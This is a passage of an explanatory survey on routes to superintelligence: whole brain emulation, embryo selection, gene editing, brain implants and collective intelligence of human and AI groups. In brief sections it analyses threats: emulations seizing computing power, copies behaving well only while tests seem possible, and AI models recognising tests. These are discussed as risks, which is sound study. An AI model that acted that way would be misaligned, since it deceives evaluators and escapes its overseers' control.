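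People then have to correct the software's tracing of each neuron. In a cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. Costs are falling quickly, though. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per finished neuron at $16,500 for the first map of a worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the price per neuron would have to fall nearly a thousandfold to bring that down to $10 billion. AI that could make the corrections would remove most of this cost.

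The images would fill one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). A description of the wiring would fill only about 2,000 terabytes, at about 100 bits for each of the 170 trillion synapses.

### Is the wiring enough?

Besides the wiring, builders need a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the simplest common model, incoming signals raise a voltage that slowly leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles in and out, but nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs.

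A model of the fruit fly brain gives some reason to think that simple models can reproduce much of what a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this 2024 model, by Philip Shiu and others, which used the wiring of more than 127,000 fly neurons and the simple voltage rule. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until the model responded correctly to sugar. It then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results. Those results mostly concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already understood well, so the score is only weak evidence that the model can predict the rest of the fly's behaviour.

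Research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring map alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully. When researchers stimulated neurons in its head and recorded how others responded, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate with chemicals released outside the synapses.

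In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete, human-checked map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Their team at Google also released preliminary data on the brain activity and wiring of a single young zebrafish. Modellers badly need such paired data to check what a given piece of wiring does.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
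|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons that steer a simulated body towards food |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Nearly the whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Particular circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | A patch of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons |
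| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The entry for human models is less advanced than it looks, because the model's builders estimated its connections from brain scans that average over many thousands of neurons. The model serves more as a test of computers than as a copy of anyone's mind.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. The company called it a complete brain emulation in a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The brain model is Shiu's, and a handful of its outputs control when the body turns, speeds up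 or grooms. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The fly's vision barely affects what it does, and learning and hormones are largely missing.

The model nevertheless comes close to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum definition of an emulation, which doesn't specify how faithful the copy must be. Shiu co-wrote their report and holds shares in Eon, as the report discloses.

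The body may matter too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system that casts doubt on centralised control. People can lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else, so a human emulation might manage with a fairly crude virtual body. It would probably need some substitute for hormones, though.

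### Why learning is the hardest part

Learning strengthens some of a brain's synapses and weakens others over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new connections and removes old ones. A scan records the brain at a single moment. If the model then holds every synapse fixed, the copy may keep the memories the person had when scanned, but it can't form new ones. It might follow a sentence, because activity in the network lasts a few seconds, but it wouldn't remember the conversation afterward.

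djbinder expects such a frozen copy to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Most demonstrations leave out lasting change, and so do both of the scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate hardware needs.

The rules by which synapses change are hard to discover because researchers need to see the same synapse before and after learning, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Researchers can stimulate neurons in a dish and watch them change, but the results may not carry over to a working brain, where sleep, stress, hormones and gene activity all affect learning.

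Small errors in these learning rules could change who the copy is. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and some sedatives make it harder to form new memories, yet people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but would drift away from the original, as a person might change after taking a drug for a long time. The errors would accumulate, so a copy that passed every test on its first day might be quite different after a year.

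One way to find the rules is to grow neurons of known types, stimulate them, fix them after a set time, and measure what has changed. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, which limits how quickly even a rich laboratory can repeat an experiment.

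However, most of the work would have to be done only once, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in how their synapses change. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University combined a wiring map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how it learns to predict sensory signals. They call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. This early model covers only one specialised circuit, far simpler than whatever allows a person to learn law or physics.

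### When it might happen

Maximilian Schons, who also co-wrote the emulation report, gives estimates quoted in djbinder's memo. He thinks that if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Sarma and colleagues cite a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, which they attribute to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

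More funding could bring these dates forward. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, emulating a human brain in our lifetime depends partly on industrialising work that is now scattered across academic laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in a human one. The mouse emulation would also give governments some warning that a human one might follow, though perhaps not much if AI was speeding up the work.

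djbinder considers what would happen if AGI came first and then turned to emulation. Finding the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on mice 2 to 4, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. One after another, these steps take between 7 and 20 months. AI could think through the problem very quickly, but it would still have to wait for neurons to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue.

### What one emulation would cost to run

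djbinder's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 chips of the same class as the H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. At $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them would be a million chips, enough for 50 emulations.

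Memory determines how many chips the copy needs. The chips must hold the current state of every synapse, including the extra information needed for learning, which takes about 3,500 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing everything would take nearly 44,000 chips. The estimate of 20,000 assumes that the builders can delete many weak synapses without harming the copy, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

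The estimate also assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, working out everything that has changed since the last signal. A simpler program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second.

| Assumption | Chips for one emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
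| Central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| No synapses deleted | 40,000 | $80,000 | 25 |
| Most weak synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |
| Every synapse updated at every step | 400,000 to 1 million | $800,000 to $2 million | 1 or 2 |
| Whole model compressed a thousandfold | 20 | $40 | 50,000 |

The last row is a guess at what builders might achieve by training a much smaller network to imitate the emulation. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates that about 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match what the brain does, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed simulation needs. djbinder thinks such a network could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour but doubts that it would capture how their beliefs develop over months.

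The required level of detail is even more uncertain. The 2008 roadmap's estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much of the brain's biology matters. If a faithful copy had to track individual molecules, no plausible data centre could run it.

The cost also depends heavily on the date. djbinder compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the emulation costs $8,000 for each hour of human work, 40 times as much. But those figures assume mid-2020s chip prices, and Schons does not expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leading supercomputer had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and a recent one has 5,400, a 540-fold increase. If memory per dollar grew as much over the next 20 years, the central estimate would fall to about $74 an hour. The emulation would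 then be cheaper than the professional, though AI would presumably be much cheaper too.

### Faster, more numerous, better

The simplest way to improve an emulation is to run it faster. The simulation moves forward in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before the next begins. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds of real time for each step. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step can last only 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything else, including messages between chips. At ten times human speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

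djbinder therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. Even that is far beyond anything running now. The model of 86 billion simplified neurons used about 14,000 chips and ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain.

The economist Robin Hanson expects much higher speeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by emulations, the typical emulation thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. Hanson was imagining a mature industry, whereas djbinder's limit applies to general-purpose chips in a data centre. At a thousand times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the computer would have to be compact and probably purpose-built. However, signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, so distant chips might not need to exchange results at every step. Hanson's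 speeds are conceivable, but nobody has built the hardware they require.

On today's chips, copying emulations adds more than speeding them up. Fifty emulations at five times human speed would do the work of 250 people, or about 1,000 if they worked around the clock instead of 40 hours a week. They might still need sleep, but their owner could replace a tired copy with one saved after a good night's rest. All 100 million chips would support 5,000 emulations, equal to roughly 100,000 full-time workers. That is enough to meet DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, unless the bar also required ten times the speed of human specialists. A thousand copies of one chemist would have to learn other subjects before they could replace a varied group of experts.

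An owner could improve the workforce by scanning unusually able people, training many copies of each in different ways and keeping the best. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people, because employers would keep choosing copies of the most productive people. Selection might make every worker as good as the best living expert, but it would not by itself produce a mind much deeper than any human's.

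Editing a copied brain might make it superintelligent. An owner could add neurons, change how quickly synapses adjust or connect several copies directly, then test the result and restore the saved version if it was worse. But small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone far cleverer would be a much larger change. Each failed edit would also happen to a person, or at least to something that behaves like one. Hanson assumes that only modest edits will work, since people could copy a brain without understanding it. Anyone who did understand it well enough to redesign it could probably build brain-like AI instead.

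### Who owns a copied person?

An emulation needs a scan, a model of how neurons behave and a lot of hardware, and each could have a different owner. A dying volunteer might sign the scan over to a research institute, a company might hold the neuron model as a trade secret, and a cloud provider might own the chips. Much the same neuron model would work for everybody's brain, so its owner could have the power to decide who gets to make emulations.

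The law has not settled whether an emulation would be a person or property. If it were property, its owner could copy, pause and delete it like any other program. An emulation with the rights of a person could presumably refuse to be copied, but it would still need $350 million a year to keep running, at djbinder's central estimate. Few emulations could earn that, so most would depend on a sponsor. Cheaper hardware would not necessarily make them independent. Hanson argues that when employers can copy workers at will, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. Much of the income would then go to the owners of the hardware.

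Stealing an emulation would be slow at first. Sending its 2,000 terabytes over a ten-gigabit connection would take more than 18 days, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run the copy. Early thieves would therefore mostly be governments and large companies. A thief who wanted a password could question the copy, then restart it from the same saved moment and try a different approach, as often as necessary. The copy would not remember the earlier attempts.

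Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that much of the danger depends on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their computers. But if computing power is easy to steal, an emulation or its backers could seize machines and fill them with copies, and governments would have reason to fear a rival doing this first. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing the technology openly, but only if computers can be made secure, because openness would otherwise help attackers too.

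They also suggest that it may be safer if scanning works before people fully understand the brain. Many people might then have been scanned by the time anyone could run a copy, so the first emulations would be varied. If scanning came last, everything else would be ready when the first scan finished, and the scan's owner could fill a data centre with copies of one person.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) explains why copies of one person could be unusually powerful. Ordinary organisations put a lot of effort into contracts, supervision and office politics because their members want different things. Copies of someone who cared more about a shared cause than about their own survival could trust each other much more. One copy might agree to do a day's work and then be deleted, knowing that the others would carry on. The group could also regularly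 replace its members with fresh copies of a trusted saved version, before their values drifted apart. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism and argues that competition would favour it, because it would waste less effort on internal conflict and could move its computing power wherever it was most useful.

Shared origins alone would not produce this. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the same money, and if one had to be deleted, each would want it to be the other. An owner who wanted a superorganism would have to find someone who didn't mind being deleted, or edit a copy until it didn't. Shulman's argument is therefore more about which groups would succeed after people had tried many than about how a typical person's copies would behave. He thinks superorganisms could override other people's values but could also help solve global coordination problems. For instance, rival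 countries might trust copies of a person they had both examined to enforce a treaty.

### Would a known character be enough?

Colleagues may have watched a person for decades before the scan, including under pressure and when the person could have gained by cheating. Their observations are good evidence of how a faithful copy would behave in an ordinary job, but weaker evidence of how it would behave if there were thousands of other copies and it could outthink everyone who might stop it. Few people have ever had anything close to that much power.

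An owner could help guard against this by testing a copy in a convincing virtual world where it seemed to be in charge, then repeating the test with a copy that had no memory of the first. But the person scanned would have known before the scan that such tests were likely, so the copy might behave well for as long as a test seemed possible. Every copy would have any flaw that the tests missed.

djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than AI, partly because developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have worked much harder on aligning it. This may be too generous to AI, since recent models are getting better at recognising tests. The concern about fidelity is harder to answer. A person's record is only useful if the copy still has that person's character, and slightly wrong learning rules or an edit meant to raise intelligence could change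 it.

Whoever pays for the scan also chooses the person to be copied. A company or government might prefer someone loyal to it over someone fair to everybody else. Even an honest copy could do little against an owner who controlled its saved states. If it refused an order, the owner could restart it from a state saved before the refusal, explain the order differently, and repeat this until it agreed. The copy's good character would protect other people only if someone else could stop the owner from doing this, for example if no copy could start without keys held by several independent organisations.

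## Could people themselves be made superintelligent?

Nobody can yet make a person superintelligent. Embryo selection, which companies already sell, might add a few IQ points to a child's expected score. Repeated selection in the laboratory or extensive gene editing could in theory add far more, but neither is ready for use in people. Brain implants help paralysed people communicate, though still more slowly than most people talk.

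### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA, and adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. According to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the first baby from an embryo screened this way for several traits was born in 2020. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence.

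A short formula gives the expected benefit over choosing an embryo at random:

expected gain = (expected maximum of n draws) × 15 IQ points × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average of 100, is 15 points. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

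R² has to come from comparisons within families, because parents choose among embryos that are siblings. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, tested a polygenic score for intelligence on about 1,000 pairs of non-identical twins. In adulthood, the correlation between the score and intelligence was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. Squaring 0.15 gives an R² of about 0.02, which cuts the gain from ten embryos to about 2.4 points. Given the sampling error, the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from 1 to 4 points.

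Nucleus reports a much better result. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company tested its newest score on about 40,000 siblings and found that it explained about 19% of the variation between them. This is the highest published within-family figure considered here, and it gives a gain of about 7 points. Nucleus advertises 14 points, but that is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and parents who skipped the test would get an average one.

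In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom projected a larger benefit, 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, according to their table as reported in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among the embryos, which corresponds to an R² of 0.50 in the formula.

| Predictor | R² | Gain from 5 embryos | From 10 | From 100 |
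|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin result from Lin and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Worked example | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Nucleus, as reported by Freedom Bunker | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Assumption of Shulman and Bostrom | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

So Nucleus's score, if it works as reported, delivers about three-fifths of the 2014 projection. Each extra embryo helps less, because it is less likely to beat the best so far. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for much stronger genetic enhancement, estimates 10.5 points from 100 embryos and only one more point from 200.

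Patients rarely have ten embryos. A typical IVF cycle yields about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using a score that would in theory add about 3 points with ten embryos, and found a gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points. If the same proportion were lost today, a gain of 7 points would shrink to one or two.

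### Objections to the predictors

Researchers build polygenic scores by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Some variants may predict high test scores only because they are more common in families that have money or access to good schools. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* stresses this problem. It probably explains much of the drop in correlation that Lin and colleagues found when they compared twins. For height, the correlation fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53.

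Nucleus largely avoids this by comparing siblings, but its 19% depends on another adjustment. The intelligence test in its data is short and noisy, and when people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus therefore estimates how well its genetic score would predict a person's underlying ability if the test were perfect. Without the adjustment, assuming a reliability of 0.6, the score would explain only about 12% of the differences in siblings' actual results, and the formula would give about 5.5 points. The adjustment is sensible because parents care about ability rather than one short test, but if the reliability figure is wrong, the estimate will be too.

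The siblings were also all of European ancestry. Polygenic scores generally predict less well for people whose ancestry is poorly represented in the data, which means many families would gain less.

Even an accurate average predicts little about one child. If siblings' IQs vary by about 10.6 points around their family's average, as the formula implies, a polygenic score that explains 19% of the variance leaves a spread of about 9.5 points. Nearly a quarter of the top-ranked embryos would then grow up to have IQs below their family's average. The professional body for American fertility doctors concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

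Selecting for one trait may also change others. Gwern finds that variants linked to intelligence are mostly associated with better health, though researchers have worried that autism and anorexia may be exceptions.

### Many generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would overcome the limit on what a single round of selection can achieve. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom allow up to six months for each round, so ten generations would take at most five years.

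Ten rounds of 7 points would add 70 points. That is probably too high, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the score would soon be used to rank combinations of genes that no living person has. But even 35 points would be a huge change. *SRG 4*, another set of notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

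Nobody has carried out this cycle with human cells. The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells, since most of the research has been in mice and rats. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast that the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. Gwern estimated that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and thought the method might not be feasible for decades. Technicians would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

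Parents may not want to select embryos for intelligence. In the surveys that EA Forum cites, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were similarly negative until the first healthy IVF baby was born in 1978.

Even extremely intelligent people might not be superintelligent. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one participant noted that people far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would still lack the time to become expert in every field. DeepMind's definition requires matching tens of thousands of specialists, which one such person could not do, though a large generation of them working together might.

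### Editing genes

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it can add variants that neither parent carries. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for three years. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company testing editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. The company aims to prevent inherited diseases, and its work is at a very early stage. Creating a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States.

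Some supporters want to engineer smarter and stronger people as well as healthier ones. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports clear interest in this at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, where about 100 people discussed human reproduction.

Editing genes to raise intelligence is much harder than correcting a disease caused by one mutation, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, matching the 7 points from embryo selection would take 35 successful edits. Each edit risks damaging the DNA somewhere else, and descendants could inherit the damage.

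Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause a difference. A polygenic score can use markers that people merely tend to inherit along with the causal variant, but changing those markers would do nothing. Writing a whole genome from scratch would allow any number of changes. In 2016–17, Gwern estimated that developing this would cost about $1 billion and take more than 15 years.

### Connecting brains to computers

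A brain-computer interface could enhance an adult, without the wait for a child to grow up, but Bostrom doubts that interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Implant surgery carries serious health risks, and a healthy person can already get most of the benefits from a screen and keyboard. For example, an implant that did arithmetic or looked up facts would save someone with a phone only a few seconds.

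His deeper objection is that the brain itself is the bottleneck. Eyes already deliver information much faster than anyone can make sense of it, so sending a textbook straight into the brain would not help a student understand it sooner. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way and there is no common format for translating between them.

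Current implants mostly send information out of the brain. Electrodes record neural activity while a person tries to speak or move, and software learns which patterns go with which sounds or movements. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced close to 2 million words at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another trial, in which a participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong.

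Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in January 2026, and no health authority has approved any of its devices, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The company says an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits per second. Neuralink's record is 11.32, according to CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), which warns that laboratories measure this in different ways. The best user can therefore choose targets on a screen about as fast as someone with a mouse, or slightly faster. That is a remarkable gain for a paralysed person, but not yet an enhancement for anyone else.

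Advocates reply that the technology is young. In October 2026, Musk predicted that output from implants would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). By then, Neuralink's speech prototype had reached 75 words a minute. Paradromics, a rival company, announced in *Think Fast* that its device could transfer more than 200 bits per second.

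That number measures how much data the hardware can carry, not how fast anyone can think. Paradromics discusses research by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that all human behaviour, from typing to talking, conveys only about 10 bits per second. The company answers that coordinating the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second, so there is more in the brain to record than our words and choices reveal. This is a good reason to build faster implants for controlling artificial limbs, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because recording an arm's movements in detail does not make a person better at physics.

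An implant could also connect its user to a powerful AI. Neuralink's engineers have already built a feature that lets a participant call up Musk's AI, Grok, though anyone can make the same request by typing. If the AI does the difficult thinking, only the AI is superintelligent, and the person still has to understand and check its answers at human speed.

### Who would hold the added ability

If a company perfected iterated selection tomorrow, the first children would need about twenty years to grow up and longer to become leading scientists, which would give rivals time to notice and copy the method. The genes would be hard to keep secret, since a rival could read their genomes from a few cells left on a cup. The company also could not own the adults, duplicate them or stop them from working for somebody else.

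A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. The logic is much the same, but each round of improvement would take a generation. AI developers can test a new model within months, so they have little reason to seek a lead by enhancing people. The proposal to enhance people before building AI would require delaying AI for decades.

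Embryo selection would also change a whole population slowly. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If a tenth of children gained 7 points, the national average would rise by 0.7 points. By comparison, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic selection, probably in part because of better nutrition.

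The effect at the top would be larger. On the bell curve, children with a 7-point advantage would be more than three times as likely as others to score above 145. If they made up a tenth of their generation, they would account for over a quarter of the people scoring above 145. If the tests worked best for rich families of European ancestry, existing inequalities would grow. Public funding could spread the benefit more widely, but it would not fix predictors that work badly for some groups.

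A government might instead use the technology to strengthen itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that differences in adoption could affect how well countries compete. Iterated selection would suit a state programme better than ordinary IVF would, because the main cost comes before the first birth and the same cell lines could produce many children. The government could raise these children together, choose their education and try to secure their loyalty. It might also select for obedience, if anyone found a score that predicted it.

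Such a programme could greatly harm the children and, eventually, other people. Enhanced adults would start with ordinary human motives, but clever people with such motives have helped dictators and built weapons. The government, however, would have to keep control of the enhanced adults for decades, despite changes of leadership and the adults' own ambitions.

Implants could concentrate control sooner. The company that makes an implant also controls its software, and users who depended on it for their work would find it hard to refuse updates or higher prices. But the company would have to find volunteers and operate on each one, whereas an AI developer can start another thousand copies of a model without recruiting anyone.

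## Can a group of ordinary minds or AI agents be superintelligent?

A group can in principle be superintelligent even if none of its members is. Companies and scientific fields already do things that no individual could, but under DeepMind's definition a superintelligence has to outperform them. Groups of AI agents have a better chance of doing so, because they can grow and communicate much faster than groups of people. It is less clear who would control such a group, or whether anyone would notice that it had become superintelligent.

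### What human groups can and cannot do

No single person knows how to make a modern computer chip. A chip company can do it because thousands of specialists each know a part of the process and managers fit the parts together. Markets coordinate people who have never met. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and builders on another continent use less of it without needing to know why. Science lets each generation start from the results of the last. Dividing up work also frees people to think. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

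Groups also fail in ways that individuals don't. Firms lose information as it passes up through layers of managers, and market prices leave out costs that fall on outsiders, such as the harm from pollution. Scientists in a field can share a wrong assumption for decades, and adding more who share it doesn't help much.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming tasks to 40 groups of three people and then to 152 groups of two to five. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* compares this with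 the 30% to 50% that general intelligence typically explains in individuals. The group factor was only weakly related to members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more equally.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and found strong support for the collective intelligence factor. The way a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research team and that the analysis left out other published work, most of which reached different conclusions. A two-factor model fitted their own data, from 85 students in 29 groups, better than a one-factor model, but 29 groups are too few to settle the matter.

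The factor also predicts group performance only weakly. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that across 857 groups it had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, so it explained about 7% of the variation.

The members' own ability may matter more than Woolley's team thought. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of students on problems with one right answer. The partners' individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with their score as a pair. On a set of trick arithmetic questions, students got 48% right alone and 70% right in pairs. If partners made their mistakes independently, at least one would have known the answer about 73% of the time, so the pairs may mostly have been recognising which partner was right. Larger groups and vaguer problems might depend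 more on teamwork.

This dispute is about why some groups do better than others. Neither side's results are much evidence about superintelligence, because a factor that ranks committees doesn't measure how far the best committee can exceed its best member. *Superminds Test* (2026) proposes testing societies of AI agents on structured group tasks of this kind, rather than judging them by how much social activity they show. For superintelligence, the most useful comparison would be between a group and a single agent with the same total computing power.

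### Services and patchworks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligence might never take the form of a single mind. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task. A translation service, for example, could far surpass every human translator without having any aims beyond translating. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could add abilities it lacked when people needed them, which would make it generally intelligent as a whole. AI research is also a set of tasks, so recursive improvement could happen across many specialised tools without any single AI rewriting itself.

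Drexler argued that AI agents with broad goals would add little of value to such a collection. But someone who wants an AI to make money with almost no supervision would probably still pay for an agent. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that development has moved in the direction he expected, since systems with many components have become dominant. He was right about that, but the components are often copies of one general model rather than separate narrow services, as with the thousand subagents that built an operating system for Claude Fable 5.2.

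In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop a related idea they call patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first arises from many narrower AI agents working together, although no single agent has it. In their example, Agent A takes on a financial report and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

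A leading model could now probably write the whole report, so the example no longer shows that a group is necessary. The economic argument holds up better, because using the most capable model for every step is expensive and a business will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Agents also need standards for communicating with tools and with each other, and two already exist, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if connecting them becomes almost effortless.

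A collection of tools could become a patchwork AGI gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing work among existing agents. Some members might be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if it hired people only for narrow or physical jobs and set all the goals itself.

### Why AI groups may coordinate better

People can talk to only a few colleagues at once, which is why large organisations need so many managers. If every manager supervises ten people, six steps separate the head of an organisation from a million front-line workers. If each step preserves 90% of the important information, 53% gets through. An AI coordinator that could deal with 1,000 agents directly would need two steps to reach a million, and 81% would get through. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could, almost literally,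 talk to every employee.

AI agents copied from one model can start with the same knowledge and aims, and a developer with spare chips can quickly add more. But more agents use more computation in total, and some work has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of a project has to be done that way, no number of agents can finish the project more than ten times as fast as one agent.

Copies have a more basic weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. This matters most when a group pools its judgments. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* calls this the wisdom of crowds and distinguishes it from groups whose members build on each other's work. Suppose that each member of a crowd estimates a quantity and the group takes the average. If everyone's errors are about the same size, then:

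typical error of the average = typical error of one member × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here n is the number of members and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. The table gives the group's typical error as a fraction of one member's.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
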